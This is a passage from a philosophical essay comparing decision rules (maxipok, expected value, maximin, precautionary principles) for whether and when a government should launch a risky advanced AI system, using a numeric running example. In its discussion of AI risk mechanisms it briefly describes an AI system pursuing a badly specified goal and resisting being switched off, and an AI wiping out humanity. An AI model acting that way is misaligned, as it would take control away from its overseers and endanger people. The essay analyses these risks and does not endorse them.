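| Launch after ten years | 98.8% | 1.235 |

Maxipok and expected value both rank the ten-year delay first, but they order immediate launch and never building differently. Under maxipok, launching immediately is better than never building only if its risk p is below 2%, the background risk of never building. This limit doesn't depend on V, the value of a future with advanced AI. Under expected value, the limit is 21.6% when V is 1.25 and 90.2% when V is 10.

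When V is 1, expected value allows the same 2% risk. In effect, maxipok is expected value maximisation for someone who thinks all OK outcomes are equally good. This is also why both rules allow a 1.2% risk when the choice is between launching now and launching in ten years.

Ignoring V usually makes maxipok the more cautious rule, but it can also make it the less cautious one. Suppose people survive the launch but live in a somewhat worse world than they would have had without AI, with a value of 0.9. If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, launching has an expected value of 0.891, and never building is clearly better. Maxipok still favours launching, because launching gives a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 98% for never building.

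It is also hard to verify that a risk is as low as 1% or 2%. Bostrom points out that when an analysis reports a very low risk, the chance that the analysis is seriously mistaken may be much larger than that risk. Suppose a safety team estimates p at 0.5%, which is below even the stricter limit of 1.2%. If there is a 5% chance that the team has made a basic error, and the risk in that case is 20%, the overall risk is about 1.5%, and the ten-year delay would be better. To show that p is below the limit, the team has to show that its methods are reliable, which is much harder than producing a low estimate.

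### When never building is itself a catastrophe

Bostrom treats extinction as only one kind of existential catastrophe. Another is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. One of his examples is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. A third kind is a future that has mature technology but wastes almost all of its potential, such as a world where unconscious machines have replaced people. The risk p therefore has to include futures in which an AI system kills nobody but permanently ruins humanity's potential.

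Bostrom compares humanity today to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could use less fuel and hover for a while, but then it would crash. It has to burn fuel faster to reach space, where it can travel safely for a very long time. On this view, a permanent ban on advanced AI might not be as safe as it looks.

Whether a ban counts as stagnation depends on how it works. Under Bostrom's definition, a mature civilisation must be able to develop any technology quickly if it decides to, but it doesn't have to use it. A rich and stable society that could lift its ban at any time would meet that condition, but one whose ban lasts only because a world government watches every laboratory and suppresses other research too probably would not.

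If there is a 10% chance that the ban leads to permanent stagnation, the probability of an OK outcome without AI falls from 98% to 88.2%, and the tolerable risk from launching rises from 2% to 11.8%. Once the chance of stagnation reaches about 14%, maxipok favours launching immediately at a 15.5% risk over a ban.

The word "drastic" in the definition also causes a problem. In the running example, a good future without AI has a value of 1, which is four fifths of the 1.25 possible with it. Few people would call that loss drastic. If V is 10, never building AI loses nine tenths of the possible value, which is much closer to what Bostrom had in mind. A chooser who considers that loss drastic has to count never building AI as a certain existential catastrophe, and maxipok then prefers any launch with some chance of success. So as V rises, the tolerable risk stays at 2% until the chooser decides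 that the loss is drastic, and then it jumps to almost 100%. Under expected value it rises smoothly. The definition can therefore decide whether maxipok favours a launch, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that writers on the subject aren't fully clear or consistent about what counts as an existential catastrophe.

Few people expect a ban to last forever. The essay *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance that humanity never builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) at more than 1% but less than 10%, assuming that AGI isn't very hard to build and that civilisation survives for a few decades. It quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He says that people worried about existential risk don't want humanity to give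 up AGI forever, and he thinks that excessive caution is a real risk but a much smaller one than insufficient caution. For people like Bensinger, the choice is between launching now and launching later, which makes the tolerable risk 1.2% in the example.

### When a rival would launch anyway

The alternative to launching can also be much worse than a ban. Suppose that if the government holds back, a less careful rival will launch its own system with a 20% risk. Holding back then gives humanity an 80% chance of an OK outcome, while launching now gives it 84.5%. Under maxipok, the government should therefore launch at a 15.5% risk, although it should not launch at the same risk when the alternative is a ban or a delay. Some AI companies reason similarly when they make their promises to pause depend on what their competitors do.

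In practice the government wouldn't be certain what the rival will do. Say it thinks the rival will launch with probability q and will otherwise wait, so that the ten-year delay is possible. The probability of an OK outcome from holding back is then

0.8q + 0.988(1 − q).

This is below 84.5% only if q is above about 76%, so a government that thinks the rival has a 60% chance of launching should still wait.

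Launching first also has to stop the rival from launching. If the rival launches afterwards at the same 20% risk, the probability of surviving both launches is 0.845 × 0.8, or 67.6%, well below the 80% from holding back. The argument for moving first therefore depends on how the first successful system would affect the second, as well as on which developer is more careful.

The rival may be reasoning in the same way. Each government may believe that its own system has a risk of 15.5% and the other's a risk of 20%. If each is more than 76% sure that the other will launch, and believes that launching first would prevent it, both will race. If each is fairly sure that the other will wait, both will wait, and the risk falls to 1.2%. Because both governments care only about humanity's survival, both would prefer the second result, and neither has a motive to cheat. They need a way to reassure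 each other, such as inspections, to lower q.

### How long to wait

If there is no rival, the question is how long a delay should last. Under maxipok, lost time has almost no cost of its own, because a few decades are a tiny part of the future. The cost of waiting is that another catastrophe may happen first. If the background risk is b per year and the government launches after T years, humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch:

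P(OK) = e^(−bT) × (1 − p(T)).

One more year of waiting reduces the first factor by a proportion b. It raises the second factor, the probability that the launch is safe, by a proportion equal to the yearly fall in p divided by 1 − p. The government should wait as long as that gain is larger than b, and launch when the two are equal:

−p′(T) / (1 − p(T)) = b.

In the timing version of the example, p starts at 20% and falls at a rate r of 10% a year, so the yearly fall is r × p. Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

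p = b / (b + r).

With a background risk of 0.1% a year, this is 0.1/10.1, or just under 1%. The risk reaches that level after about 30 years.

| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Probability of an OK outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 95.4% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 95.0% |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first ten years, which add almost 12 percentage points to the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The years from 20 to 30 add less than one. Launching immediately lowers the chance by 16 percentage points, while waiting 50 years instead of 30 lowers it by only about one, so waiting a decade or two too long does little harm.

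Bostrom's 2026 formula for life expectancy has nearly the same form, but uses a person's 2.5% yearly risk of dying instead of the 0.1% yearly risk to humanity. In the example, someone following his formula waits only 0.3 years, while someone following maxipok waits 30 years because the yearly risk is 25 times smaller.

The background risk of 0.1% a year is an assumption with little evidence to check it against. Bostrom notes that the British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change used the same figure, which amounts to a 9.5% chance of extinction in a century. He also calls estimates of 10% to 20% for total existential risk this century fairly typical. Spread evenly, these come to between 0.1% and 0.2% a year, but they include the danger from AI itself and so overstate the risk from everything else. The main example uses a lower figure of 0.2% over ten years, or about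 0.02% a year.

| Background risk per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 46 years | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1.0% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9.1% |
| 2.5% | none | 20% |

A government that sees itself in great danger, for example because it fears a nuclear attack within a few decades, may put its own figure near the bottom of this table. It would then launch an AI system at a risk far too high for humanity as a whole, even if it used the same formula.

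The formula also depends on how long the background risk lasts. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century without AI, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. If only AI could end that danger, never building it would almost certainly lead to catastrophe. The main example sets the total background risk at 2%, which makes sense only if the other dangers fade as civilisation grows wiser or better protected. If they don't fade, launching eventually would be better than never building AI, even if the system remained very dangerous, with a risk far above 2%.

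Safety research might also stop making progress. If the risk from launching fell to 5% after 14 years and then stayed there, waiting longer would add background risk without making the launch safer. Maxipok would then recommend launching at 5%, whereas if progress continued it would recommend waiting until the risk fell to 1%. Two people who follow maxipok and agree that the present risk is 5% can therefore disagree about whether to launch if only one of them expects further progress.

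### The critique of Dichotomy

Maxipok treats a barely acceptable future and a wonderful one as equally good. Nick Beckstead raised early doubts about this in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He accepted that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously but denied that this singles out existential risk, because many other actions might also affect that potential. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop the objection in full in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

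MacAskill and Assadi identify an assumption that would justify maxipok, which they call Dichotomy. It holds that possible futures fall into two clusters, one with very little value and one with very high value, and that nothing people do can lead to a future in between. If this is true, the only way to improve the future is to make the good cluster more likely. They report that Bostrom made a similar point, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories" and less useful when they vary continuously.

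To show what maxipok leaves out, they divide the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The action is x, and the baseline b is what happens if the person wastes the time or money she controls. The gain from the action is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

An action's impact can be divided into existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok counts only existential impact.

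In the running example, never building can serve as the baseline, with a P of 0.98 and a K of 1. An immediate launch at 15.5% lowers P to 0.845 and raises K to 1.25:

| Option | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, at 15.5% | −0.135 | +0.211 | +0.076 |
| Launch after ten years | +0.008 | +0.247 | +0.255 |

Maxipok ranks the launch below a ban because it leaves out the 0.211. Expected value includes it, which makes the total positive. The ten-year delay is better than an immediate launch on both parts, so the critique doesn't affect the choice between those two. It matters when the government must choose between a dangerous launch and a permanent ban.

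MacAskill and Assadi give another case, in which maxipok is the less attractive rule. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also make the future 5% less valuable by permanently reducing cultural and moral diversity and giving the authorities more control over citizens. The expected value is 0.99 without the world government, and the value is certain to be 0.95 with it. Maxipok recommends the world government even though its trajectory impact (−0.05) outweighs its existential impact (+0.01).

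Bostrom could reject the world government for a different reason. In his 2013 paper, he warns that a state able to monitor the whole population would create a serious existential risk, because it might become permanently repressive. If the chance of that is more than 1%, maxipok also recommends against the world government. But the example assumes a certain, moderate loss, so a defender of maxipok can't answer it by pointing to a different danger.

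Counting trajectory impact doesn't always favour launching sooner. MacAskill and Assadi worry partly about lock-in, where values, institutions or a distribution of power become practically permanent. They suggest that people might delay AGI to have more time for moral reflection first. Suppose that in the running example ten more years of debate and better institutions would raise V from 1.25 to 1.3. Delaying would then have an expected value of about 1.28, while launching now can't exceed 1.25, so the government should wait even if launching were perfectly safe. Maxipok would instead recommend launching at any risk below 1.2%.

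### Three defences of Dichotomy

People who accept Dichotomy might expect good societies to improve until they are close to ideal. Any future good enough to achieve 1% of its potential would then go on to achieve perhaps 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controls the world might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so that they can't change his mind.

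A more economic argument for convergence is that selfish wants run out. Someone who owned billions of galaxies would have nothing left to buy for herself, so even a weak wish to do good would direct most of her spending. But some selfish wants have no limit. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect as many stars as she can. Others might spend their wealth on mistaken moral ideals, such as endless temples to a favourite god. Convergence therefore isn't inevitable, although these examples don't show how likely a middling future is.

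Another defence of maxipok is that value has an upper limit, which would also solve the problem of fanaticism. MacAskill and Assadi admit that, by their own common-sense intuitions, if a hundred billion people were living happily on a restored Earth, with little suffering and no wars, no better future would be worth a 99.9% risk of extinction. If such a world is near the limit, most futures in which humanity survives and does well may be about equally good.

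They answer that the ceiling would have to fall within a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it but well above the value of the world today, or there would be little to gain from protecting the future. A ceiling on good futures also doesn't imply a floor under bad ones. A world full of suffering seems to get worse without limit as more people suffer, so bad futures would vary widely in value instead of clustering. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so even a minute chance that someone fills them with suffering could make humanity's survival bad in expectation. The best action might then be to promote extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends. This argument depends on how likely such futures are. One objection is that people who can end their own lives would rarely remain in permanent misery, unless someone kept them alive to make threats.

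The last defence claims that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other. If a joule of energy used ideally produces over a thousand times as much value as a joule used in other likely ways, any future that misses the ideal is almost worthless by comparison. There is some evidence that experiences vary this much. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their next most intense. But people's senses usually respond to stimuli logarithmically, so doubling a lamp's light output makes it look much less than twice as bright, and some research finds the same pattern for pleasant feelings. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about this claim.

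They argue that Dichotomy would fail even if the claim were true, because different groups may control different parts of space. If one group uses its share ideally and the others don't, the value of the whole future depends on the size of that share, and could be anything from almost nothing to the maximum. The original division could last, because star systems are so far apart that they may be easier to defend than to conquer. A defender of Dichotomy can reply that with very many groups, the differences between them would average out, so most futures would have similar total value and surviving until the division would matter more than anything else. The argument is therefore strongest if a few powers divide space among themselves, in which case each power's initial share matters a great deal.

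Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. If someone gives some credence to two clusters and some to a continuous range, her overall estimate will include many middling futures. MacAskill and Assadi concede that the two-cluster view could still dominate her estimate if far more were at stake when it is true. But they doubt that anyone can compare the stakes across moral theories reliably enough to establish this. The same method would also give more weight to theories on which the stakes are larger still, which leads back to fanaticism.

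Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of everything short of extinction fade in the long run, as those of ancient Egypt's dynastic struggles have. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a rule about the survival of civilisation rather than maxipok, and that such a rule would not count it as a failure if an AI wiped out humanity and continued civilisation on its own. They also reject the premise, because a digital system could copy itself exactly, store backups and check whether its goals have changed, which would allow it to enforce the same constitution indefinitely. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

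### Does a rule of thumb need to be true?

One argument against maxipok targets a precise version of it: in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the possible overall gain might have to achieve at least 88% of the possible gain from reducing existential risk. One reply is that Bostrom never claimed this. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which is neither true nor false and should be judged by whether people who follow it choose better than they would with another simple rule. A counterexample like the world government shows that the rule has exceptions, which Bostrom had already acknowledged.

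This reply is right about Bostrom's text, but it doesn't show that maxipok passes the test. In the running example, the rule works very well for choosing between launching now and launching later, where both options lead to the same future, but badly for choosing between launching and a ban, because it ignores the large difference between their futures. A chooser can tell these cases apart before applying the rule by asking whether the OK outcomes of her options are about equally good.

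Another reply is that a much weaker form of Dichotomy would be enough to support maxipok. Suppose that most changes that could become permanent and have predictable effects would either do little harm or destroy more than nine tenths of what humanity could have achieved. The second kind would count as existential catastrophes, which people following maxipok would already try to prevent. This version allows uncommon exceptions, such as an even division of space between a good civilisation and a bad one. MacAskill and Assadi's arguments are more damaging to the strict version, since they mostly show that middling futures are possible. Nobody knows how likely such futures are.

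Maxipok also has a political advantage. The United States and China could agree to avoid ending the world without agreeing on what a good world would look like. Agreeing on which values or institutions to make permanent would be far harder. *Against Maxipok*, published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes replacing the single focus on existential risk with a wider class of "grand challenges", defined as decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. These include decisions about the legal rights of digital beings and the ownership of space. The paper stresses that widening the focus doesn't make reducing existential risk any less valuable.

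Maxipok narrows down what people have to find out to choose between stopping AI development and pressing ahead. A reader who commented on Forethought's article wrote that nobody knows whether stopping or pressing ahead before "the bad guys" would reduce the risk, and that most other discussion is meaningless until someone does. The uncertainty is real, but the conclusion is too strong. In the running example, people would need to know whether the chance of a rival launching is above about 76%, and whether a successful first launch would stop the rival's. Intelligence agencies and inspectors can gather evidence about a rival's plans, but the effect of the first system on the second is much harder to judge before anyone has built either.

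## Maximin and the precautionary principle

To follow maxipok, a government has to estimate how likely catastrophe is under each of its options. Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option, so a committee that can't agree on the probabilities could still use it. But the rule gives a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction the same weight as a 30% chance.

Suppose that only AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Never building it then guarantees a future worth 1, while launching it immediately leads either to a future worth 1.25 or to a catastrophe worth 0. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it rejects the launch whenever the probability of catastrophe, p, is above zero, even if success were worth 10,000. It also rejects a launch after ten years of safety work if a 1% chance of catastrophe remains, because the worst outcome is still 0. Maximin therefore supports a permanent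 ban unless safety research shows that catastrophe is impossible.

### When every option can end in catastrophe

If a ban carried no risk of catastrophe, maximin would reject any launch that did. But the running example also has a background risk of 2%, so never building can end in catastrophe as well. All the options then have a worst outcome of 0. Maximin ranks them equally, and gives the government no reason to prefer a ban to a launch that is 99% likely to kill everyone. Some versions of the rule break ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. These are 1.25 for a launch and 1 for a ban, so the launch ranks higher unless it is certain to cause a catastrophe.

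Bostrom argues in his 2013 paper that nobody can eliminate existential risk completely. For instance, a change in the state of empty space, triggered in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, might be about to reach Earth and destroy it. Every plan therefore has imminent extinction as its worst outcome, so maximin favors whichever plan gives people the greatest benefit before then. He concludes that maximin implies that "we ought all to start partying as if there were no tomorrow", which he finds implausible. Maxipok avoids this conclusion because it compares the probabilities of extinction, which differ between plans even when the worst outcome is the same.

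The ranking changes again if some outcomes are worse than extinction. If an AI system could keep everyone in permanent servitude, with a value of −1, the worst outcome of a launch is −1 and that of a ban is 0, so maximin again rules out any launch. If a world government enforcing the ban could become permanently repressive, also with a value of −1, the options tie once more. The recommendation therefore depends on which remote possibilities the chooser considers, and maximin provides no rule for choosing them.

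### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher John Rawls, maximin's best-known defender, never proposed it as a general rule. He used it in his theory of justice, where people choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. As Sunstein recounts, Rawls thought the rule most suitable when three conditions hold together:

- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
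- She cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
- The options she rejects have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into his Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, under which people should take precautions against the worst case when all the conditions hold. His example is a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. B is the maximin choice. That seems right if nobody knows the odds, though A would look better if it were 99.99999% likely to pay the $100.

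Gardiner applied the principle to climate change. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and he thought the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He also required the threats to be realistic, so a chooser may dismiss outcomes that aren't credible.

Whether AI meets the conditions depends on the chooser's values. Extinction is an outcome that people could hardly accept, and its probability is deeply uncertain, although a range from 1% to 30% isn't complete ignorance. The condition about gains is harder to meet. Someone who values a future with advanced AI at 1.25 may be willing to give up the extra quarter for safety. For someone who values it at 10, a ban sacrifices nine tenths of what humanity could have, so Gardiner's principle doesn't apply. The disagreement about values that moves the limit under expected value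 from 21.6% to 90.2% therefore also affects whether to use maximin at all.

The realism requirement excludes Bostrom's example, since few people would call the sudden collapse of empty space a credible threat, but it does not remove the background risk in the running example. That risk is twice the lowest value in the range for p, so anyone who dismisses it as unrealistic needs a reason other than probability to keep taking AI risk seriously. If the background risk counts as realistic, a ban no longer guarantees a good future, and Rawls's condition about a secure minimum fails. Sunstein also points out that calling an outcome unrealistic already assigns it a rough probability. Gardiner's principle therefore needs rough probabilities, though not precise ones.

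*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that giving bad outcomes extra weight, even when their probabilities are known, is a better foundation for focusing on the worst case than a dislike of unknown probabilities. If so, the case for precaution would still hold even if researchers could measure the probabilities exactly.

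### Sunstein on maximin without probabilities

Sunstein treats maximin as a serious option for regulating AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and existing knowledge may not be enough to assign it a probability. He then considers four objections.

The mildest objection is that the rule is trivial. People should obviously pay $1 to remove a danger of catastrophe when they know nothing about its probability. The hard cases are those where precaution requires large sacrifices, and Sunstein thinks AI is one of them, since eliminating its worst-case scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The same objection weakens Gardiner's treatment of climate change, because a country that strictly followed maximin would cut emissions so fast that energy prices, unemployment and poverty would probably rise.

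Economists have also objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose maximin. She would turn down a 99.9999% chance of great wealth to avoid a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, even if her alternative was almost certain to be very bad. Sunstein replies that the objection relies on probabilities that the chooser is assumed not to have. But he concedes that it has force when she knows a range. If the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin may require enormous sacrifices to remove a danger she knows is small. The committee in the running example also knows a range, but an extinction risk of at least 1% is far from small.

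Sunstein also rejects Friedman's objection that there is no real difference between risk and uncertainty. He takes most seriously the objection that complete ignorance about probabilities is rare. Regulators can usually find a range, and sometimes that is enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it without knowing where in the range the truth lies. He answers that complete ignorance, though rare, does occur, and that people are now living through some cases of it.

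His own position depends on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and on how much people lose by guarding against it. Suppose a new technology could bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, but a $10 million loss isn't a disaster, and the ban could forfeit $2 billion a year. A society facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability could also spend everything guarding against the first few and have nothing left for serious harms with a 90% chance of happening.

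Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, when the gains are not hugely different, and when caution doesn't mean giving up too much. The running example arguably meets these conditions when V is 1.25 and there is no background risk, but it doesn't when V is 10. He nonetheless ends by calling strong protective measures reasonable when nobody knows the probability of a real catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

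Earlier warnings of this kind are a reason for some care in applying the argument. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops met his conditions, and the political theorist Jon Elster argued similarly against nuclear power. Sunstein says that both examples now look badly out of date. Their safety record so far can't prove that caution was unreasonable when people knew less, but it shows how easily people can underrate what they give up by being cautious.

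### What harm, what evidence, what response

Maximin is only one way to make precaution precise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes interpretations of the principle as a decision rule, as a standard of evidence, and as a procedure, such as deciding who has to prove what.

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* builds every version of the principle from three parts: a harm condition (how bad the threat must be), a knowledge condition (how strong the evidence must be) and a recommended precaution. The versions below differ in all three. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* quotes the wording of the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration and the later Wingspread Statement. The last row describes a rule from Hans Jonas, which Rendall's *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017), an early workshop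 draft, sets out and defends.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement | Harm to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Take precautionary measures |
| Gardiner's core principle | Outcomes people could hardly accept, with little to gain from running the risk | A realistic threat with no reliable probability | Choose the option with the least bad worst case |
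| Jonas's imperative | Destruction of humanity, or of what is essential to it | A well-grounded possibility, as opposed to a mere fantasy | Refuse the gamble |

The Rio version only rules out one excuse for doing nothing. The Wingspread version requires action but doesn't specify how much. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes that stronger versions drop Rio's restriction to cost-effective measures, which is why they can conflict with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the running example, only Gardiner's and Jonas's versions could rule out a launch by themselves.

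The evidence condition is difficult to set. If any unsupported claim of harm is enough, a government might have to act against bicycles, but if it has to wait for near-certainty, the principle will hardly ever apply. Tomasik's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* criticizes the popular version, in which people assume the worst until someone proves otherwise. He imagines two new pesticides, each tested in a single preliminary study. One looks very likely to cause cancer and the other shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst about both has to spend equal effort on controlling them, which is wasteful. Tomasik would rather she used rough probabilities of harm, such as 0.9 and 0.4, than set both to 1.

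Even so, Tomasik supports great caution about transformative technologies. His argument resembles Bostrom's for putting safety before speed, and it relies on expected value without a special rule for worst cases.

### When precaution forbids everything

Precautions can be dangerous too. The philosopher Neil Manson points out that deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions might conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which might bring militarist governments to power, which might start a nuclear war. A principle that forbids any action with a possible catastrophic result would then forbid both cutting emissions and not cutting them. In the running example, it would forbid launching now (15.5% at the best estimate), never building (2%) and waiting ten years (1.2%). The government has to do one of these, so the principle can't help it choose.

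Steel responds by requiring proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend against the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means that it must prefer less burdensome precautions. In the running example, a government could make the principle consistent by tightening the evidence condition so that the principle forbids only options with an estimated extinction risk above 2%. This rules out an immediate launch but allows a ban or a ten-year delay. Efficiency favours the delay if the government thinks losing ten years is less bad than giving up advanced AI for good.

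This result is sensible, but the principle now requires an estimate of p. The risk it tolerates has also risen from zero to 2%, the same limit that maxipok sets when the alternative is a ban.

Rendall would instead limit precaution to certain kinds of threat. If extinction were infinitely bad, any action with the slightest chance of causing it would be infinitely bad too, and nobody could choose between actions. He therefore treats the loss as enormous but finite, so that probabilities matter. He would reserve Jonas's imperative for a few threats, such as climate change and nuclear war, where people understand how the harm would come about and have good reason to think one course more dangerous than the other. For most actions they have no such reason. He concedes that some far-fetched dangers are harder to dismiss. Adapting an example of Elster's, he imagines that television broadcasts might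 attract aliens who would either save the Earth or destroy it, and notes that the two chances are unlikely to cancel out exactly. It seems absurd to stop broadcasting because of this, but he thinks people shouldn't reject the question without considering it.

AI fits this test only partly. People who worry about AI can describe a mechanism, in which a system pursues a badly specified goal and resists attempts to switch it off. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no tested theory yet connects this mechanism to a probability. It is clearer which option is more dangerous, at least in the running example, where launching now is riskier than a ban for any p above 2%.

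Jonas's imperative is less well supported for AI than for the cases he had in mind. Rendall defends it as a shortcut to the results of an expected value calculation, because gambles with humanity's survival threaten immense losses for limited gains. Burning more coal fits that description, but advanced AI might not, because success could cure most diseases or greatly improve the whole future. At V = 1.25, maximizing expected value already permits a risk of up to 21.6% when the alternative is a ban, so a rule against every such gamble no longer gives the same answer. When the alternative is a ten-year delay, which keeps the benefits, the rule works much better as a shortcut.

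In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read also narrows the principle to threats whose downside could be indefinitely bad, and argues that this version escapes the usual criticisms. The narrower principle no longer applies to pesticides or bicycles. But it doesn't help when both options carry such a threat, as they do if AI is humanity's best protection against some other cause of extinction.

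### Precaution and trade-offs

A consistent version of the precautionary principle can still conflict with the idea that people may sometimes accept more risk for a greater benefit. Martin Peterson proved this for several versions in 2006. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) extends the proofs to cases where the chooser can't compare all the probabilities or all the outcomes.

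The more important proof concerns a cautious-sounding rule for choosing between two options that could each end in catastrophe, where neither catastrophe is better than the other and neither is negligibly unlikely. The rule is never to choose an option that makes catastrophe sufficiently more likely than the other does. Stewart shows that this contradicts a very weak assumption about trade-offs, that choosing the riskier option would be acceptable in at least one such case. For example, someone who would accept a 2% risk of extinction in a world free of poverty over a 1% risk in a miserable one has to give up the rule, if she counts a doubled risk as sufficiently more likely.

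Defenders have tried to reject the assumption about trade-offs. Boyer-Kassem argues that people may have no common scale for comparing fatal outcomes with other outcomes, and Steel argues that no amount of ordinary benefit exactly offsets a given increase in the danger. Stewart replies that his proof needs only one case in which the riskier choice is permissible, not a common scale or an exact offset. This answers both objections well, but a defender can still deny that any benefit makes the riskier choice permissible. A defender can also insist that only a very large difference in risk counts as "sufficiently more likely", which makes the rule easier to defend but less often useful.

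Stewart suggests first keeping every option that has the highest expected value under at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then using precaution to choose among them. In the running example, the first step eliminates the ban, because a ten-year delay has a higher expected value at every p. An immediate launch survives because it is slightly better than the delay when p is at the very bottom of its range, but precaution then favours the delay.

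### Risks small enough to ignore

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to critics, including the editors of *Nature*, who had dismissed talk of extinction by AI as fearmongering.

Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. An emergency room accepts many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so harmful, while a criminal court requires strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Wrongly dismissing a danger to the whole species would be worse than either mistake, so Price thinks people who want to dismiss such a danger need far stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it. He doesn't claim to know which side is right about AI.

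He illustrates the danger of ignoring warnings with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather and had argued for hours against launching. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

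Price takes his benchmark for AI from commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this figure as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The lowest value in the range for p, 1%, is 100,000 times higher.

A risk too large to ignore may still be worth taking, so it matters how the 1 in 10 million figure is used. If it is the level below which a government may ignore a risk, the risks in the running example are clearly too large to ignore. If it is the highest risk any option may carry, it rules out even the ban, because the ban's 2% background risk is 200,000 times that limit. Precaution then again forbids every option. Price's argument supports the first use much better than the second.

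Maximin becomes far more usable if the chooser ignores any possibility less probable than a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 3%, the chooser ignores the background risk, so a ban guarantees a value of 1. The chooser also ignores the dangers of the ten-year delay, which makes its worst outcome 1.25. An immediate launch with p = 15.5% still has a worst outcome of 0, so maximin picks the delay. The tolerable risk rises from zero to the cut-off, and any launch with p below 3% counts as perfectly safe.

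The verdict then depends on the cut-off and on how the chooser divides up the possibilities. Mitchell Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who have an absolute duty not to kill civilians and ignore any possibility below 0.3%. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's does, it will hit one of two buildings, equally likely, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Boris must not fire, because 0.4% is above the cut-off, but Doris may, because each of her two possible disasters has a probability of only 0.2%.

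The same thing can happen with AI. With a cut-off of 1.1%, the ten-year delay passes if the government counts extinction during the wait (0.2%) and extinction by the AI (1%) separately, but fails if it adds them. A company could get an immediate launch past the cut-off by dividing a 15.5% risk into sixteen kinds of failure, each with a probability just under 1%.

Lowering the cut-off whenever someone divides the possibilities more finely doesn't solve the problem. Barrington adds a third commander, Morris, who may fire his missile because its chance of going astray is slightly less than 0.3%. Someone then offers him a prize for a successful test, drawn from so many equally likely prizes that each has a tiny probability. If he lowers the cut-off far enough to count the prizes, he also has to count the malfunction, so adding a prize makes a permissible test forbidden.

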